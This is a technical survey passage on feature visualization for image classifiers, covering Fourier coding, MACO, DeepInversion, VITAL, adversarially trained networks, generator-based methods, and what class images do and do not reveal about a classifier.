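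Nguyen and colleagues compared constraints on class images in their work on the different forms of a class such as "grocery store". They found that total variation kept edges that blurring lost, and that it worked as well alone as with jitter. All the methods still left unnatural colours and repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. One update can both strengthen an existing ostrich and start new ones, and the gradient doesn't separate the two. To reduce this repetition, they began with heavy smoothing, which gives one blurry object in the middle, and then updated the central pixels more often than the edges. The resulting images contain far fewer duplicates and look more like ImageNet photographs, which tend to show a single central object. However, the method imposes that composition, so the images are not evidence that the network learned it.

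### Rotations, scalings and Fourier coding

*Feature Visualization* combines a longer series of random transformations with a different way of storing the image. At every step the program pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5% either way, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. The pattern must still score well after these changes, which suppresses noise even more effectively than jitter alone. The transformations again bias the image towards features that survive them, so a detail whose exact angle matters to the network will lose some of its strength.

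The new way of storing the image uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. Each wave has a coefficient, and the ascent adjusts the coefficients $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns coefficients back into pixels, and $w$ multiplies each coefficient by a fixed weight. Coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones in natural photographs, so the weights fall roughly as one over the frequency.

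The weights apply twice, once when back-propagation computes the gradient for $z$ and again when the updated $z$ becomes an image. Plain gradient ascent therefore changes each wave in proportion to $w^2$. Compared with ascent on pixels, this favors a wave with 1 cycle across the image over one with 50 cycles by a factor of 2,500. Fine patterns can still form, but only if the gradient keeps pointing toward them over many steps.

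Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training set and stores the image in coordinates that are uncorrelated. A step in the new coordinates is more likely to produce a colour combination that occurs in photographs.

Fourier coding changes the path of the ascent and therefore which local maximum it approaches, but unlike a penalty, it does not change which images are local maxima. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a constraint. The distinction may matter little in practice, because people stop the ascent while the image is still changing, so the image they get depends on the path.

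Zhu and Cangelosi still used Fourier coding in 2025 to suppress high-frequency noise, with the formula $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$ and no frequency weights. Without weights, the transform only rotates the coordinates and rescales them all equally, so plain gradient ascent would follow the same path as it would on pixels, with a different step size. Any benefit must come from something else, such as an optimizer like Adam that adapts its step separately for each coefficient.

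### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

These methods worked reasonably well on the networks of 2015 to 2017 and poorly on deeper ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in a vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits the image into patches and processes them without convolution. They used the Fourier coding of *Feature Visualization* to make ten images for each ImageNet class, and compared the average strength of each frequency with that in real photographs. The synthetic images had far more energy in the high frequencies, while images made for older networks such as VGG did not. The team suggests that in very deep models the weights favouring coarse waves no longer keep out fine patterns, however many random transformations one adds. The comparison does not establish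 this link to depth.

Their method, MACO, takes away the optimizer's control over the strength of each frequency. A Fourier coefficient is a complex number, $z = re^{i\varphi}$. The magnitude $r$ says how strong the wave is, and the phase $\varphi$ says where its crests lie. Shifting the crests of many waves so that they line up produces an edge, without making any wave stronger. Fel and colleagues also cite experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. MACO proceeds as follows:

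1. Compute the Fourier transform of many natural photographs and average the magnitudes, $r = \mathbb{E}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$. One computation serves for every later image.
2. Choose starting phases $\varphi$ and build the image $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi})$.
3. Add a little random noise, cut out a random crop, on average about a quarter of the image, and enlarge it.
4. Run the network, read off the class score and back-propagate to the phases.
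5. Change the phases in the direction that raises the score, leave $r$ alone, rebuild the image and repeat. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps.

The method needs no penalty weight $\lambda$, and only two random transformations.

Fel and colleagues made 500 class images with each method for each of three networks. They measured the distance from these images to real photographs of the class in two ways and tested whether six other classifiers recognized the intended class.

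| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearby real images (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier coding | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Distance between distributions, FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier coding | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| Recognized by other classifiers, range over six | MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |
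| | Fourier coding | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |

The first two measures favour MACO almost by design, because it copies the frequency content of real photographs, yet the difference in FID for ResNetV2 is under 2%. Recognition by other networks is better evidence, because six other networks would be unlikely to correctly label an image full of noise that relies on one network's peculiarities.

The team also removed the parts of MACO one after another. On FlexiViT, the full method had an average class score of 5.12. Without the transparency mask, which fades out areas that the optimization hardly changed, the score was 5.05. Also removing the random crops raised it to 8.18, and then removing the noise raised it to 11.7, while both distances to real images grew. The more photograph-like images therefore had lower scores, so a high score is a poor measure of a visualization's quality.

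A study with 174 participants tested whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour. Each participant saw four class images and two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought the network would score higher for that class. People who saw MACO images chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw Fourier-coded images or no class images. Fourier-coded images gave no significant advantage over no class images. The study tested only output classes, so it provides no evidence about hidden channels.

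MACO introduces its own bias by giving every image the same mixture of coarse and fine detail, whether the class is "balloon", often a smooth shape against an empty sky, or "chainlink fence". Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some features a network relies on, including ones that only happen to accompany a class. MACO also does not rule out high-frequency artefacts, which *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* found in MACO images for a newer network, DINOv3. It still became a common choice. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses it to picture directions inside a network, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to picture groups of neurons that contribute to a prediction.

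### A penalty is an assumption about images

As the previous section noted, the squared-norm penalty amounts to assuming a bell curve around the average photograph. Every other penalty contains a similar assumption. Maximizing $S_c(x) - \lambda R(x)$ gives the same image as maximizing its exponential,

$$e^{S_c(x)-\lambda R(x)} = e^{S_c(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)} .$$

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that the second factor works as a prior, $p_{\text{reg}}(x) \propto e^{-\lambda R(x)}$, which gives the plausibility of each image before the network's score is taken into account. A total variation penalty makes smooth images more plausible. MACO's constraint is an extreme case, in which images with the wrong Fourier magnitudes have zero plausibility and those with the right magnitudes are equally plausible whatever their phases. Random transformations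 leave the prior unchanged but replace the score in the first factor with its average over transformed copies of the image.

The finished image is the best compromise between the two factors, and nothing in it marks which part came from which. The two-pixel classifier makes this easy to see. Keep the squared-norm penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ and add a smoothness penalty $\mu(x_1-x_2)^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives

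$$x_1 + x_2 = -1, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = \frac{7}{1+4\mu}.$$

With $\mu = 0$ this is the familiar class image $(3,-4)$. With $\mu = 1.5$ it is $(0,-1)$, so the first pixel is zero even though the classifier still gives it a weight of 3. In the previous section the first pixel was zero because a rival class also used it and the ascent maximized the probability. The two images differ only in contrast, so no one could tell from the picture which explanation applies.

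One can check whether a pattern comes from the network or the constraint by running the same network with different constraints. A striped texture that appears with decay, total variation and MACO more likely comes from the network, while one that appears with only one of them may come from the constraint.

The penalties used by Yosinski and colleagues encode nothing about beetles, yet some of their images showed beetles with a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. They concluded that this structure had to come from the network, which suggested that earlier images failed partly because the priors used to make them were too weak, and that the classifier had learned more than a few distinguishing textures.

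### Why the highest-scoring image is not a typical one

Even with a perfect prior, the most probable image in a distribution can be unlike nearly all the images drawn from it. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence contains about 400 tails.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a version for images. If each of $d$ pixel values independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable image is all zeros, the blank average photograph. But a random draw almost always lies about $\sqrt{d}$ away from it, and the chance of landing within half that distance is at most $e^{-9d/64}$. With 100 values, this chance is below one in a million. With the 150,528 values of a ResNet-50 input, the typical distance is 388 and the bound is $e^{-21{,}168}$.

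A class image is the peak of such a distribution, with the class score added in. Real photographs of goldfish vary in lighting, pose and background, and most show only some of the evidence for the class. The ascent adds whatever evidence raises the score and the penalty permits, such as more orange, more fins and more copies of the fish. MACO avoids the collapse towards a blank image by holding the magnitudes at photographic levels, but it still searches the allowed phases for the highest score. Adding a little randomness to the optimizer doesn't help either, because the result stays close to the peak. In the bell-curve example, the random changes would have to be about as large as the typical distance, and at that point the procedure is close to drawing random samples from the distribution instead of maximizing.

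## Drawing on real images: feature statistics, adversarially trained classifiers and generators

Penalties, jitter and Fourier weights encode only general facts about photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and nothing specific to fish, fur or doors. Since 2016, researchers have drawn stronger priors from real photographs. Some use the typical activations of a network's hidden layers, some retrain the classifier to ignore small changes to its input, and some search the outputs of a separate image generator. The resulting pictures are much easier to recognize. But a prior that contains information about fish can add parts of a fish that make no difference to the classifier, so with each method it is unclear how much of the picture comes from the network under study.

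### DeepInversion: averages stored in the network

ResNet-50 normalizes the output of every convolution. The layers that do this, called batch-normalization layers, keep a running average of each channel's mean and variance during training, and the finished network uses the stored values to process new photographs. ResNet-50 contains 26,560 such means and as many variances. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, treated these numbers as a summary of the training photographs. Their method, DeepInversion, searches for

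$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; -\log P_c(x) + \alpha_{TV} R_{TV}(x) + \alpha_2 \|x\|_2 + \alpha_f R_{\text{feature}}(x),$$

$$R_{\text{feature}}(x) = \sum_l \|\mu_l(x) - \hat\mu_l\|_2 + \sum_l \|\sigma^2_l(x) - \hat\sigma^2_l\|_2 .$$

Here $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma^2_l(x)$ are the means and variances of the channels in layer $l$ for a batch of synthetic images, and $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma^2_l$ are the stored values. Without $R_{\text{feature}}$, the method produces an ordinary class image with a total variation penalty and an intensity penalty. Yin and colleagues call this simpler version DeepDream and use it as their baseline. It constrains the pixels and the output but none of the hidden layers.

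With the feature term, other networks classified the images correctly much more often. Yin and colleagues made images for ResNet-50, which assigned all of them to the intended class, then tested them on other ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-18 classified 94.4% of the DeepInversion images correctly, compared with 28.0% of the baseline images. For VGG-11, an older design, the figures were 80.1% and 6.7%.

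Yin and colleagues also trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch to imitate the original network's outputs on 140,000 synthetic images. It classified 73.8% of real ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77.3% for the original, so the images carry much of the information a network needs for this task. In a smaller experiment with 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the new network's accuracy was 37% when trained on the baseline images and 84% on images made with the feature term added.

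DeepInversion uses no photographs and no second network, so everything in its images comes from one trained network, though not all of it comes from the class score. The feature term uses stored averages that describe photographs of all 1,000 classes, so it pulls the images towards typical amounts of everything, including sky and grass. Yin and colleagues point to clouds around a balloon and water around a catamaran. The clouds and water could be evidence that the classifier uses the surroundings to recognize the object, or the feature term could have put them there.

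Yin and colleagues are similarly unsure what causes a weakness in their images, which tend to have similar colours and simplified backgrounds. The network may retain only what it needs for classification, so it might keep the details of a bear's head but just a general green for the grass. They also suspect that the random noise from which every search started contributes, and they observed that the style varied with the optimizer's settings.

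### VITAL: matching photographs of the class

Many newer networks have no batch-normalization layers, and the stored averages mix all classes. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, instead use real photographs of the chosen class as the reference, by default 50 random ones from the training set. They also found that activations often do not follow a bell curve, so they match each channel's whole distribution rather than only its mean and variance.

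For each channel, the program sorts the synthetic image's activations from lowest to highest. It does the same for every reference photograph, and then averages the lowest values across the photographs, the second-lowest values, and so on. The loss compares the two sorted lists:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_l \frac{1}{C_l P_l} \sum_{k=1}^{C_l} \sum_{j=1}^{P_l} \big(z_{k,(j)} - r_{k,(j)}\big)^2 .$$

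Layer $l$ has $C_l$ channels and $P_l$ positions. The value $z_{k,(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest activation of channel $k$ in the synthetic image, and $r_{k,(j)}$ is the corresponding average for the photographs. The full loss adds small penalties on total variation and intensity.

Suppose an "eye" channel has four positions, and its activations in the synthetic image are 7, 2, 9 and 8. In the photographs, the sorted averages are 0, 0, 1 and 6. The 9 then has a target of 6, the 8 has a target of 1, and the other two have a target of 0. Gradient descent keeps one eye and removes the rest, whereas ordinary activation maximization tends to add eyes because each one can raise the score. But sorting discards the positions, so the loss does not require the remaining eye to be in the right place. The supplement to *VITAL* gives the distorted structure of a Persian cat as an example of local detail lost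 in this way.

For class images, the loss does not include the class score, so the weights that connect the penultimate layer to that score do not affect the result. The goldfish label only determines which photographs serve as references. If most of them show an aquarium, aquarium features will appear in the image whether or not they raise the goldfish score.

Görgün and colleagues made three images for every ImageNet class with each method. They checked whether ResNet-50 assigned each image to its intended class, then repeated the test with CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP classified each image by the class description that fitted it best, such as "a photo of a goldfish".

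| Images for ResNet-50 | Right class, by ResNet-50 | Right class, by CLIP | In CLIP's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coding | 21.3% | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 29.7% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Real photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly | – | 69.1% | 92.2% |

The ResNet-50 column partly reflects what each method optimizes. DeepInversion maximizes the probability of the class, so its 100% is unsurprising. MACO raises the class score on random crops without penalizing the scores of other classes. ResNet-50 labelled MACO's "Maltese dog" image as a silky terrier, with coral reef second. Görgün and colleagues attribute such errors to irrelevant features in the images. Settings may also matter, since other classifiers recognized most of the MACO images that Fel and colleagues had made for a related network.

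DeepInversion's result with CLIP depends heavily on how many images the program makes at once. The table gives the figure for batches of 64. With a batch of one, CLIP recognized only 4.7% of the images, although ResNet-50 still assigned every image to the right class. A plausible explanation is that a single image has to match averages taken over all of ImageNet. Suppose a stripe channel averages 5 on zebras and 0.1 on everything else, so that the stored mean is close to 0.1. A zebra made alone is penalized for its stripes. In a batch with 63 other animals and objects, the mean is only about 0.18, so the penalty is small.

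VITAL's images are nearly as recognizable to CLIP as photographs, but its loss rewards a close match to photographs of the class, so recognizability alone is weak evidence that the images are faithful to the classifier. In an experiment in the supplement, changing the reference photographs made the images less recognizable but barely affected how the classifier labeled them. Görgün and colleagues contaminated the reference sets with 5, 10 or 20 photographs of other classes. CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while ResNet-50 still assigned more than 99.8% of the images to the right class.

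A second version of the method accounts for how the network uses its features by multiplying each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the target. Layer-wise relevance propagation calculates this estimate by starting at the target and dividing its value among the units of each earlier layer according to their contributions. With this weighting, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, kept the cap and the colour of its spore print, while other parts of the mushroom faded. Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between an image that people can easily understand and one that is faithful to the classifier's reasoning. The table's figures are for the unweighted version.

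For hidden units, relevance weighting is part of the standard method. A channel that detects beaks may often be active in photographs that also contain grass, and matching all the activations would add grass to its image. Relevance reduces the influence of the grass because it contributes little to the beak channel. (The method can also picture the channels that matter most for a class.)

In a user study, 58 volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how well class images fitted the class name and how well images of hidden units fitted real image patches that activate the unit. VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. The hidden-unit task favours VITAL, which optimizes its images to match such patches. In a third task, the volunteers described a class image in their own words without seeing its name. Görgün and colleagues used a language model to score how close each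 description was to the class name, and the median score for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods. This task is harder and gives no hints, so it is better evidence that people can tell what the images show.

The differences were smaller in a multiple-choice test with 42 people, modelled on earlier studies. For class images, participants answered correctly every time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% of the time with MACO and 90.5% with Fourier coding. For hidden units, they answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier coding. The test covered only four classes and nine hidden units.

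### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

Another way to get recognizable images is to change the classifier. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on each photograph. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss that any small change to the photograph can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

At each training step, the program runs a short gradient ascent on the photograph to find a harmful change $\delta$ no longer than $\varepsilon$. It then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered photograph correctly.

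In the previous section's example, an invisible change of 0.01 to every colour value, with a total length of 3.9, raised the score by 15. If adversarial training limits the effect of any change of this length to 2 points, the overall size of the weights has to fall by a factor of about 7.5. To raise the score by 15, the ascent then has to change each value by about 0.075, which a person would see.

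This argument explains why the changes must be large, but not why they don't look like noise. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, suggest that the choice of $\delta$ explains this. People also ignore small changes to a picture, so training a network to ignore them pushes it towards the kinds of features that people use. *MAGIC* (2022) cites another conjecture, that adversarial training keeps the gradient closer to the directions in which natural images vary, but neither conjecture is a full explanation.

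Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, adversarially trained a standard ResNet-50 and made class images with plain gradient steps, without penalties or a generator. The images showed recognizable objects for a wide range of ImageNet classes. The team still used real photographs to make the starting images. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of each class's photographs and drew every starting image from it, so each one had roughly the right colours in roughly the right places.

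The images reached an Inception score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently. The images did much worse than BigGAN's on FID, which measures distance from real photographs (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception score to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to produce confident predictions in other classifiers too.

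For a controlled comparison in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, Boychev (2023) trained two ResNet-50 networks on the same 150 ImageNet classes, one ordinarily and one adversarially. Boychev drew the starting images for both from the same kind of normal distribution.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on attacked photographs | FID of class images |
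|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.1% | 0.9% | 237.5 |
| Adversarial training | 55.8% | 35.4% | 81.2 |

Real photographs had an FID of 7.6. Since the starting images and the ascent were alike, the improvement must come from the difference between the networks.

Engstrom and colleagues see this as an advantage over earlier methods, because penalties and generators add assumptions to the image, whereas plain ascent on an adversarially trained network depends on the network alone. They also maximized individual units of the penultimate layer, starting from noise and from various photographs. In the adversarially trained network, a unit produced the same recognizable pattern from every start, and the test photographs that activated it most also contained that pattern. In the ordinary network, the result often just looked like the starting image.

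The assumptions are now in the network's weights, however, because training put them there, and the images are faithful to a network with those weights. The network that Santurkar and colleagues used classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76%. It does not use some features that the ordinary network uses successfully, including ones that people cannot see. Substituting its goldfish image for the ordinary network's would hide this difference.

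In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph until its penultimate activations nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph. With the ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked almost the same as before, even though its scores for every class nearly matched those of the other photograph. With the adversarially trained network, the activations came close only when the altered photograph began to look like the other one. The noise in an unconstrained class image may therefore accurately show what raises the ordinary network's score.

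As a compromise, *MAGIC* uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, which is trained against smaller changes and keeps a high accuracy. But conclusions from its images apply only to that classifier, so anyone who wants to know about an ordinarily trained one still has to study it directly.

### Searching through an image generator

A generator lets researchers keep the ordinary classifier and restrict the search to realistic pictures. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a network $G$ that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The generator was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from codes, where each photograph's code was its activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. A second network was trained at the same time to distinguish the generator's pictures from photographs, which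 forced the generator to make more realistic pictures.

To make a class image, the program adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; S_c(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\| .$$

Each step generates an image from the code $y$, computes the image's class score, and back-propagates the gradient through the classifier and generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The program also clips every number in the code to a range based on real photographs, which improved the images considerably.

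Codes from convolutional layers, whose units each cover a small part of the image, led to many repeated fragments, while codes from the first fully connected layer produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a fully connected code can affect the whole image, so the optimizer does not have to set the number of objects separately in each part of it.

A generator can add content to a class image that has no effect on the class score. Suppose the two-pixel classifier, with weights $(3,-4)$, is given a third pixel that it ignores. Suppose also that the third pixel was always twice the first in the generator's training photographs, so that the generator computes $G(y_1, y_2) = (y_1,\, y_2,\, 2y_1)$. With the penalty $0.5\|y\|^2$ on the code, the best code is $(3,-4)$ and the class image is $(3,-4,6)$, in which the ignored pixel is the most intense.

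Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their images reflected the classifier or the generator. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. To make the copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the quarters for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. They used the same generator throughout, trained only on normal photographs. The images made for the altered classes still showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details.

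The classifier can therefore push the generator to make images well outside the range of normal photographs, and it does determine large-scale features such as colour and arrangement. The test is less informative about details that don't affect the classifier's output, like the third pixel in the example, because the generator can fill them in with whatever usually accompanies the rest of the image.

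Nguyen and colleagues also tested why images for "school bus" rarely showed a whole bus. Only 2% of the training photographs showed one in a standard view. The researchers moved those photographs into a separate class and trained a new classifier. The image for the new class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows. Since the generator could draw a whole bus, the partial buses in the earlier images reflected the training photographs.

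The generator worked best with CaffeNet, the network whose codes it was trained on. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50, and the team could not tell whether the different architectures or the greater depth was responsible. A comparison between networks would therefore partly measure how well each one suits the generator. A recognizable image is also poor evidence that a classifier has learned its classes well. A classifier trained on only a tenth of ImageNet, with an accuracy of 20.2% on new photographs, still yielded recognizable images, although they were worse than those of a well-trained network.

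### Plug and Play: more varied images

The generator's images for one class tended to look alike. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, they were mostly close-ups of a flower against a green background, much like the nine training photographs that activate the class most strongly. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the search for a single best code with a procedure closer to random sampling. It changes the code $h$ at each step by

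$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(h_t) - h_t\big) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log P_c(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the code towards more plausible codes of any class. $R$ is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from codes, and the difference between its output and its input points roughly towards more plausible codes. The $\epsilon_2$ term raises the probability of the class, and the $\epsilon_3$ term adds random noise to encourage variety.

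Older methods correspond to particular settings of these three numbers. Applied to pixels with $(0, 1, 0)$, the formula gives unconstrained ascent, which produces fooling images. Replacing the autoencoder with a pull towards zero gives the squared-norm penalty. The 2016 method applies the same pull to the codes and adds no noise.

In the best version, $R$ is the generator, which turns a code into a picture, followed by the original encoder, which turns the picture back into a code. The cardoon images became much more varied, closer to the range of random photographs from the class. The noise probably contributed little, since the team set $\epsilon_3$ to $10^{-17}$ and found that larger amounts often made the images worse. They attribute the greater variety to the learned prior on codes.

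Variety among the generated images helps show what the classifier contributes. If every image of a class contains the same feature while the background changes, that feature is more likely to matter to the class score. But the generator may have learned that two features always occur together, and more samples from it would not reveal this. The generator is also limited in what it can produce. The ImageNet-trained generator produced convincing alleys and hotel rooms for a classifier of places, but when Nguyen and colleagues steered it with captions, it often failed when asked for people or giraffes, which are not among its training categories.

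### Searching for a prompt

Newer generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in several steps, usually under the guidance of a text prompt. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search for a prompt whose images a classifier assigns to the chosen class:

$$t^* = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log P_c(G(z,t))\big].$$

Here $z$ is the starting noise and $t$ is the prompt. The optimized part of the prompt is one or more vectors in the format that the text encoder uses for words, though they need not correspond to any real word. A researcher can add fixed words, such as "the shape of", to direct the search to one aspect of the image.

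The program draws new noise at every optimization step, because with fixed noise the prompt would end up producing only one picture. Back-propagation has to pass through the whole diffusion process, which can take hundreds of steps, so Pennisi and colleagues used a faster diffusion model that needs fewer than ten.

They report better images for class outputs than earlier activation maximization methods produced. The result for "padlock" is more informative, because the optimized prompt gave images of wood with no padlock in them. If what the text-to-image model had learned about padlocks had determined the images, they would probably have included one. The wood must therefore reflect something in the classifier, which apparently treats it as evidence for the class. This classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the result may not hold for an ordinary one.

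Pennisi and colleagues turned this observation into an automatic test. For each of the five penultimate features most important to a class, they generate ten images and use segmentation models to measure how much of each image the class's object covers. If the object is mostly absent, the test marks the feature as spurious, meaning that it accompanies the class but isn't part of it. Their main experiments used 90 ImageNet classes, chosen so that the number of spurious features among the top five, according to earlier human labels, ranged evenly from zero to five.

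*DEXTER* (2025) also uses a text-guided diffusion model and adds written reasoning to the explanation. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* groups DEXTER with DiffExplainer as methods that optimize prompts to study outputs such as a classifier's confidence in a class.

### When the target has no name

The diffusion model was probably trained on many captioned pictures of goldfish, so some prompt will produce images that the goldfish output responds to. It is harder to find a prompt for a hidden unit, because the unit may respond to a particular curve, a mixture of textures, or several unrelated things. The optimized vectors need not be real words, but the search is still limited to sets of images that the diffusion model can produce from some prompt. *A Distributional View* proves that if no prompt produces the ideal set of images for a feature, the best available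 set has to depart further from natural photographs to reach the same average activation.

The paper tested DiffExplainer on 100 hidden features of DINOv3, a vision network. A variant of a sparse autoencoder had found these features, which are directions in a hidden layer. Raters saw four images per feature and scored how clearly the images showed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Method | Average activation | Human score | Score from GPT-5.4 | Score from Gemini |
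|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |

In the human ratings, a powerful image generator thus had almost no advantage over MACO's fixed Fourier magnitudes. The paper's own method, EnergyDPS, guides the diffusion process directly with the feature's activation and scored 2.92. This evidence is limited because only four people took part and the study comes from a paper that introduces a competing method. The study also did not test class outputs under the same conditions, so the contrast between classes and hidden features comes from comparing separate studies.

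Pennisi and colleagues faced a related difficulty in their test for spurious features. A penultimate feature usually contributes to several classes, so an image that maximizes it may show an object from any of them. Their test needs to know whether one particular object is present, and they therefore added the class probability to the objective:

$$t^* = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log P_c(G(z,t)) - a_f(G(z,t))\big],$$

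where $a_f$ is the feature's activation. The resulting image shows the feature together with evidence for that class. This fits their purpose, but it is less suitable for finding out what else the feature responds to.

Reference photographs cause a similar problem. For a class, VITAL can take 50 photographs with the right label, but for a hidden unit it has to search the training set for the patches that activate the unit most. These patches already suggest what the unit detects before the synthesis begins. They may also show unrelated things. Channel 485 of ResNet-50's penultimate layer responds both to burritos and to the bodies of dogs, and Görgün and colleagues had to sort such patches into clusters and make a separate image for each.

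Generator codes do not depend on names or labels in this way. Nguyen and colleagues used Plug and Play to target a hidden unit of AlexNet known as a face detector, and obtained human faces, dog faces and things that barely resembled faces, such as the windows of a house. But a generator can produce only what its codes cover. The 2016 version rendered the faces of people and animals poorly, so its images for units that detect faces were less clear than those made with hand-designed penalties.

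## What class images tell us about a classifier

When a finished class image is fed back into the classifier, the class score is high, so the image's pattern as a whole is enough to raise the score. This is true whether the image looks like noise or a photograph. People usually want to conclude more than that, and the small classifiers from earlier sections show where the extra conclusions fail.

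### Sufficient, but not necessary, common or decisive

The pattern is sufficient as a whole, but some parts of it may not matter. In the generator example, the class image was $(3,-4,6)$ and the classifier did not use the third pixel. Setting that pixel to zero leaves the score at 25, while setting the first to zero lowers it to 16. The image alone does not show which parts matter, so one has to remove a part and run the network again to find out.

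The network may also not need the pattern to recognize the class. For the class with two forms, $S(x) = \max(3x_1, 4x_2)$, the best class image is $(0,4)$, with a score of 16. The image $(5,0)$ scores 15 even though it lacks $x_2$, the only feature in the class image. Likewise, a "grocery store" image full of apples does not mean that the network needs apples to recognize a storefront.

The pattern also does not have to be common in real photographs. The ascent itself uses the weights and the prior, not how often a pattern appears in photographs, and many of the fooling images described earlier got high probabilities from patterns that resembled no photograph.

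Explaining a particular decision requires experimenting on the photograph itself, for instance by covering parts of it. With weights $(3,-4)$, a photograph with pixel values $(0,-5)$ scores 20, and the whole score comes from the dark second pixel. The class image also has a bright first pixel, but the first pixel contributes nothing to this photograph's score.

### Dumbbells with arms

The best-known diagnosis from class images comes from *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from noise and made images for several classes, using a prior that kept neighbouring pixels correlated. Their "dumbbell" images contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had not fully separated the object from the person lifting it, and guessed that it might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm.

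The arms are reasonably good evidence about the network, because a prior that only favours smooth images contains no information about arms. But the post reports no follow-up on photographs, so it doesn't establish that the network would label an arm without a dumbbell "dumbbell", or that it would miss a dumbbell lying on a gym floor. The class image could show arms even if both claims were false, since the ascent adds anything that raises the score even a little. One could check the guess about the training set separately by looking through the training photographs.

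### Checking a suspected cue

Later studies followed up their synthetic images with such tests. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned branches and trees with no birds, which suggested that the network could produce this caption without a bird in the image. To check, the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still described a bird.

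The same survey also reports that synthetic videos for a network that recognizes activities looked like unrelated frames from, say, a basketball game. The team therefore shuffled the frames of real videos. The network's top labels stayed much the same, so they depended little on the order of events. Class images can also expose programming errors. If a bug swaps the colour channels before training, the network's accuracy may look normal, but its class images have the wrong colours.

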